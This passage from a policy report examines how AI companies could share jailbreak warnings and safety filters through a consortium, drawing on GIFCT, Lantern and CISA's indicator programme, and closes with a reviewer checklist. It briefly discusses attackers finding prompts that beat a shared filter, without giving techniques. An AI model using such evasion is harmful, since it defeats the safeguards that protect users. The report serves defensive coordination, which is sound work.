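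Real filters fall somewhere between the two columns because companies train them on similar material and they make some of the same mistakes. Attackers can also try many prompts, and once they find one that beats the shared filter, they can use it on all six models. If the filter leaks, every company has to replace it at once. The shared filter may therefore lose its advantage quickly if members don't repair it promptly.

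Companies can avoid much of this risk by sharing training examples instead of a finished filter, so that each company trains its own classifier. A company that uses a common filter can add a different check behind it. Chang and colleagues found that models trained separately on the same data have different weaknesses, which gives some support for this approach. But they tested how models respond to jailbreaks, not how classifiers detect them, so a consortium should compare its members' filters before relying on them to have different weaknesses.

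### Agreeing on mitigations through public standards

A standard lets companies agree publicly on what a defence should achieve without sharing the defence itself. For example, it could require filters to read whole conversations and specify how to measure missed attacks and false alarms. Company A could comply without revealing its threshold, and a small developer outside the consortium could also read the standard. The standard should be a minimum that companies can exceed.

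Such standards are hard to write while defences are changing so quickly. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, point out that it is unclear what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should decide. A requirement about general results or testing should last longer than one that names a particular type of classifier, which attackers might soon defeat.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body to set standards for the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight by the end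 of the year or early in 2027.

The plan is modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Without that oversight, the new body would lack one of the main checks on FINRA, which answers to a government regulator. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

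李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and accredit auditors. These plans do not include exchanging filters, but the authority's standards could still help companies that do so. If every company measured filters the same way, a recipient could judge a claim that a filter stops 96% of attempts without relying on the sender's definition of success.

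Its incident rules would need care. The Frontier Model Forum warned in May that confusing information sharing with incident reporting can produce schemes too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight.

In September the organisers had not settled who could join, how the authority would enforce its standards, or how to divide the testing with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre. They did not expect to evaluate Meta or many open-model developers in the first round. Some people in the industry worried that the authority would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers, which might have to meet standards they had little chance to shape. No launch had been reported by early December 2026.

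## Judging whether a sharing scheme works

A sharing consortium is harder to check than a filter. An auditor can test a filter by attacking it, but a consortium's members can hold weekly calls and exchange thousands of files without making any model safer. Schemes against terrorist content, child abuse and ordinary cyberattacks have published figures for years, but some measure activity rather than success.

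### What to measure

A consortium exists to shorten the time between one member discovering an attack and the others being protected against it, so it should measure that time. In the fictional consortium, Company A first saw the split-question attack on 3 November. Suppose it sends the threat record on 7 November, Company B opens the record on 8 November, and Company B's new filter goes live on 14 November. That is 11 days in total, including four before Company A sent the record. Faster work at Company B would not have shortened those four days, so the consortium needs all the dates and not just the total.

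Any measure of how quickly recipients block an attack after it is reported to them should include the slowest time as well as the median. If four recipients block it within five days and a fifth takes 40, the median is five days at most, but the attack still works on the fifth company's model for more than a month.

The *Annual Report* of INHOPE, a network of hotlines that handle reports of child sexual abuse material, states that a local hotline reduces removal times "from up to 41 days to as little as 1.4 days". This seems to compare the slowest removals without a hotline with the fastest removals with one, so the typical improvement could be much smaller.

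The share of warnings that lead to a change is also a useful measure, but a warning can be worth sending even if the recipient changes nothing. The recipient might test the attack and find that its filter already stops it. Recipients should therefore report whether they changed a defence, tested the attack and found that it failed, already knew about it, or never looked. Only the last is clearly a failure. Members who aim for a high share of changes can raise it by holding back early, uncertain warnings, which may be the most valuable kind.

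Warnings can also do harm. An engineer may spend a week on an attack that never worked, or a company may close a legitimate customer's account because a rival listed it. Members should count the accounts they close after a warning and later restore on appeal, though this count misses customers who leave without appealing.

The number of known leaks is only a minimum. A consortium can look for leaks by giving each recipient a slightly different version of some harmless detail, such as the order of the examples, so that a leaked copy shows which recipient it came from.

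Members don't have to contribute equally, since the company with the most users will probably see the most attacks. But if one member supplies nearly everything, the scheme depends on that member staying.

Company B might have found the attack by itself a day later, even without the warning. But if its logs show that the attack had been in its traffic for two weeks and nobody had noticed, the warning probably made a difference.

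### Why counting items misleads

Most schemes report how many items their members shared, because software can count the items. INHOPE's hotlines exchanged 4,781,125 records of suspected abuse material in 2025, up from 1,055,210 in 2024. INHOPE calls this an increase of more than 450%, but it is about 353%. The rise could mean there was more abuse, hotlines got better at finding it, or one of them began uploading in bulk.

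If a consortium measures contributions by counting prompts, AI companies could easily inflate the count. A company could use a language model to reword one jailbreak a thousand times and be credited with a thousand contributions, while a message about a new type of attack would count as one.

### The terrorism-content database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit that began in 2017 with four technology companies as members. It runs a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist content. A member that finds such content adds its hash to the database, with labels that explain why the content qualifies, such as that it glorifies an attack. Other members can compare their users' uploads with the database.

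After a match, the second company flags the content for human review and decides what to do under its own rules, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). The hash is threat intelligence and removing the content is a mitigation, so the database separates the two about as clearly as a scheme can.

At the end of 2025, GIFCT's database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, or about six hashes per item. Members had added about 123,500 hashes over the year, and the total grew by about 5%, but the number of distinct items hardly changed. GIFCT's *2024 Annual and Transparency Report* (2025) also gives about 408,000. The extra hashes may help to catch edited copies, and members delete old entries as well as adding new ones. Nearly 120,000 of the hashes, about 5% of the total, relate to one killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022.

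GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, but only 23 companies and services were using its database or connecting to it. Anthropic joined during the year, and X, one of the founders, left to concentrate on its own safety work.

Members can comment on each other's hashes, which should reveal mistakes. By the end of 2024 they had commented on about 2% of hashes, nearly always to agree. GIFCT also had researchers from START, a US centre that studies terrorism, recommend ways to make the database more accurate and transparent. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* set 2025 as the year to carry out the recommendations, but at the end of that year members had still commented on about 2% of hashes. GIFCT doesn't report how many matches the hashes produced or how much content members removed as a result, so outsiders know how large the database is but can't judge its effect.

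### Lantern

Lantern publishes more about results. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of companies against online child sexual abuse, launched it in 2023 to share what it calls signals: web addresses, hashes, keywords, AI prompts and account details. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, a company must check by hand that a signal concerns a real violation before uploading it. Lantern does not support automated enforcement; recipients must investigate for themselves and may act only if they find a breach of their own rules.

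Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025, almost as many as in all previous years combined. The table compares that year's results with those in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that shared signals | 8 | 15 |
| Companies that shared outcomes | 9 | 21 |
| Accounts that recipients acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses that recipients acted against | 135,077 | 27,646 |
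| Pieces of content that recipients acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |

More companies took part, but they acted against less than a third as many accounts. A reader who saw only the number of signals would have missed this drop. The drop does not prove that Lantern became less effective, because companies report outcomes voluntarily and keep changing how they record them. The Tech Coalition treats its figures as a confirmed minimum and warns against reading much into year-to-year changes. But it acknowledges that some signals describe old activity that recipients have already dealt with, and it wants members to prioritize recent events. It plans to collect outcomes throughout the year instead of relying on an annual survey.

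Two of Lantern's choices would suit an AI consortium. It excludes actions taken by the company that supplied the signal, so it doesn't credit work that company would have done anyway. It also plans to record cases where a signal matches something the recipient had already acted on. Roblox and Discord found such matches in one investigation, and the signals gave them more confidence in their earlier decisions.

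Individual cases suggest that a few well-explained signals can achieve a lot. In one, Meta was helping police investigate a man who shared abuse material and appeared to be arranging payments. Meta passed on signals with an explanation of the case, and the payments company Block used them to find and close 18 connected Cash App accounts. The Tech Coalition believes Block would otherwise have had difficulty recognising the payments. The Tech Coalition chose which successes to describe, so these cases show what Lantern can do but not how often.

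A trial with financial companies comes closer to measuring how often signals are useful. Six organisations shared 1,935 signals, which supported 108 investigations, according to the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*. That is about one investigation for every 18 signals, although several signals may have contributed to the same investigation.

### When shared signals become shared removals

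Critics worry that companies have little freedom in practice to decide for themselves how to act on a signal. The consultancy BSR, which assessed Lantern's effects on human rights for the Tech Coalition, warned that laws could pressure companies to act on every signal they receive, and that some might do so automatically. A company that reviews a signal, leaves the account open and turns out to be wrong has a record of having ignored a warning, whereas one that closes an innocent person's account may lose only one customer. Reviewing each signal also takes staff time, while accepting another company's judgement takes almost none.

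The schemes' defenders can point out that GIFCT's database does not trigger any action on another member's platform and that Lantern requires an independent review. According to BSR, companies in Lantern also promise not to accept contributions to its database from governments, and to disclose any government request for access within 14 days. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* credits both organisations with studying the human rights risks, consulting outside groups and reporting regularly. Participants in the discussion it describes wanted companies to examine these risks continuously rather than occasionally.

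These safeguards make automatic removal a breach of Lantern's rules, but they do not show how often it happens. The best evidence would be the share of matches that a recipient reviewed and decided to leave alone. A share close to zero would mean that either the signals were extremely accurate or the reviews were not real. Neither organisation reports this share in its 2025 figures. The nearly unanimous comments on GIFCT's hashes are consistent with both explanations.

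The same problem could be worse in AI, because only a few companies offer the most capable models. If five rivals closed a startup's accounts solely because Company A warned them about it, the effect would be similar to a group boycott, even though they hadn't agreed to one. A reviewer could take 100 accounts that members closed after a shared warning and ask each company what evidence it had found itself.

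### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government's experience shows that sharing a large volume of indicators may achieve little. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016, following the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. AIS sends indicators and defensive measures between computers in real time. It is free for participants and costs about $1 million a month to run.

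The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) audits the programme every two years. The figures in this table come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
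| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The apparent collapse in sharing in 2022 and the apparent recovery in 2024 were each mostly due to one participant. A federal agency that had supplied about nine million items stopped in 2022. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and added more than four million items to each of two collections, making up 89% of the one open to all participants and 83% of the one for federal agencies. If these were the same items, the yearly total counts them twice. Meanwhile, the programme had about a third as many participants as in 2020. The Record reported that an earlier audit partly blamed the decline on the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data.

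Many participants also found the information hard to use. Federal agencies and companies interviewed for DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) said that most indicators lacked the context needed to decide what to do. CISA said that the number of indicators had risen by more than 162%, but could not validate the figure. The inspector general had already asked for better quality in the previous audit, recommending more staff and system upgrades (DHS OIG, 2020), but the same problems remained.

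The private participants who spoke to the auditors for the 2025 report found AIS useful. But only ten of the 135 participants the auditors approached responded, and none were federal agencies. Organisations that had lost interest in the programme were probably less likely to reply.

The complaints were about missing context rather than missing mitigations, so they do not show that a warning needs to come with advice. Someone who receives a suspicious network address needs to know who used it, when, for what purpose and how sure the sender is. These are facts about the threat, and Company A's threat record includes such facts without including the company's filter. AIS carried defensive measures as well as indicators, but the audits did not compare how useful the two were, so we cannot tell from them whether more advice would have helped.

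The audits suggest a danger in removing too much from a warning. Some of CISA's indicators came from classified sources, and the background could stay secret even after analysts had cleared the indicator for release. A company's lawyers could cause the same problem by deleting every line that might reveal commercial know-how. Before sending a warning, Company A could test whether it has removed too much by checking that an engineer who had not worked on the case can read the edited version and say what they would do next.

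Legal compliance does not replace these checks. In 2025 the inspector general found that CISA had met the Act's requirements, even though participation had fallen by 65% from its peak.

### The evidence from AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum has published much less than any of these schemes. In May it claimed concrete improvements, which is some evidence that members found the exchange useful. But it gave no figures, it has an interest in presenting its work favourably, and readers cannot tell whether members would have made the improvements anyway.

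Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold examples, but a weaker reason to withhold all figures. The Tech Coalition publishes totals in a field that is at least as sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so even a total can reveal confidential information, a problem that Lantern, with 31 companies, largely avoids. If the forum reported a single warning about a model's biological capabilities, people would try to work out whose model it was. The forum could report ranges, publish a year late, or let an independent auditor examine the records and release only the conclusions. In May the forum said it aimed to share more updates and lessons from the work over the following months.

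Researchers have tried to judge AI companies' sharing from public documents. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to share information with other companies and governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Four concern information sharing:

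- whether the company shares information with other companies
- whether it shares information with governments
- whether there is a forum or mechanism for sharing
- whether that forum or mechanism shares information on risks.

The researchers gave a company one point for each indicator it had met by the end of 2024. They judged this only from the company's own published material, not from leaks, news reports or outside analysis.

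The average score across all 30 indicators was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst at showing that they protect their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 scored zero.

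The forum's members may have scored well partly because two of the indicators concern membership in a forum or use of a sharing mechanism, and partly because they are large companies that publish a lot about their models. A score of zero means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, so a company that shared useful warnings privately could score badly. None of the four indicators measures whether a warning helped anyone. The evidence also ends three months before the forum's members announced their sharing agreement, so the study can't be used to judge how well the agreement works.

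The study is more informative about how hard it is to check a promise that requires no reporting. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilling them. They also suggest companies could publish a report after six months on what they did about each commitment. Members of a sharing agreement could do the same.

### A checklist for an outside reviewer

A reviewer could ask an AI consortium for these figures, covering the past year:

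1. The dates on which a member discovered each attack, sent the warning and, at each recipient, opened it and put a defence in place. From these, the reviewer can calculate the median and slowest times to protection.
2. The share of warnings that led to a changed defence, a failed test, a reply that the recipient already knew, or no response.
3. The number of distinct attacks that members shared, not counting reworded copies.
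4. The share of warnings that came from the largest contributor, and the number of members that sent none.
5. The number of accounts that members reviewed because of a shared warning, with how many they closed, left open and later restored on appeal.
6. The number of known leaks, and what the consortium did to look for others.
7. The success rate of a sample of shared attacks against each member's model, before the warning and 30 days after it. An independent tester should run these attacks.
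8. The time to protection for warnings that members sent alone and for those that came with a mitigation. The reviewer should compare similar attacks, because members may add a mitigation mainly when the problem is urgent or hard to fix.
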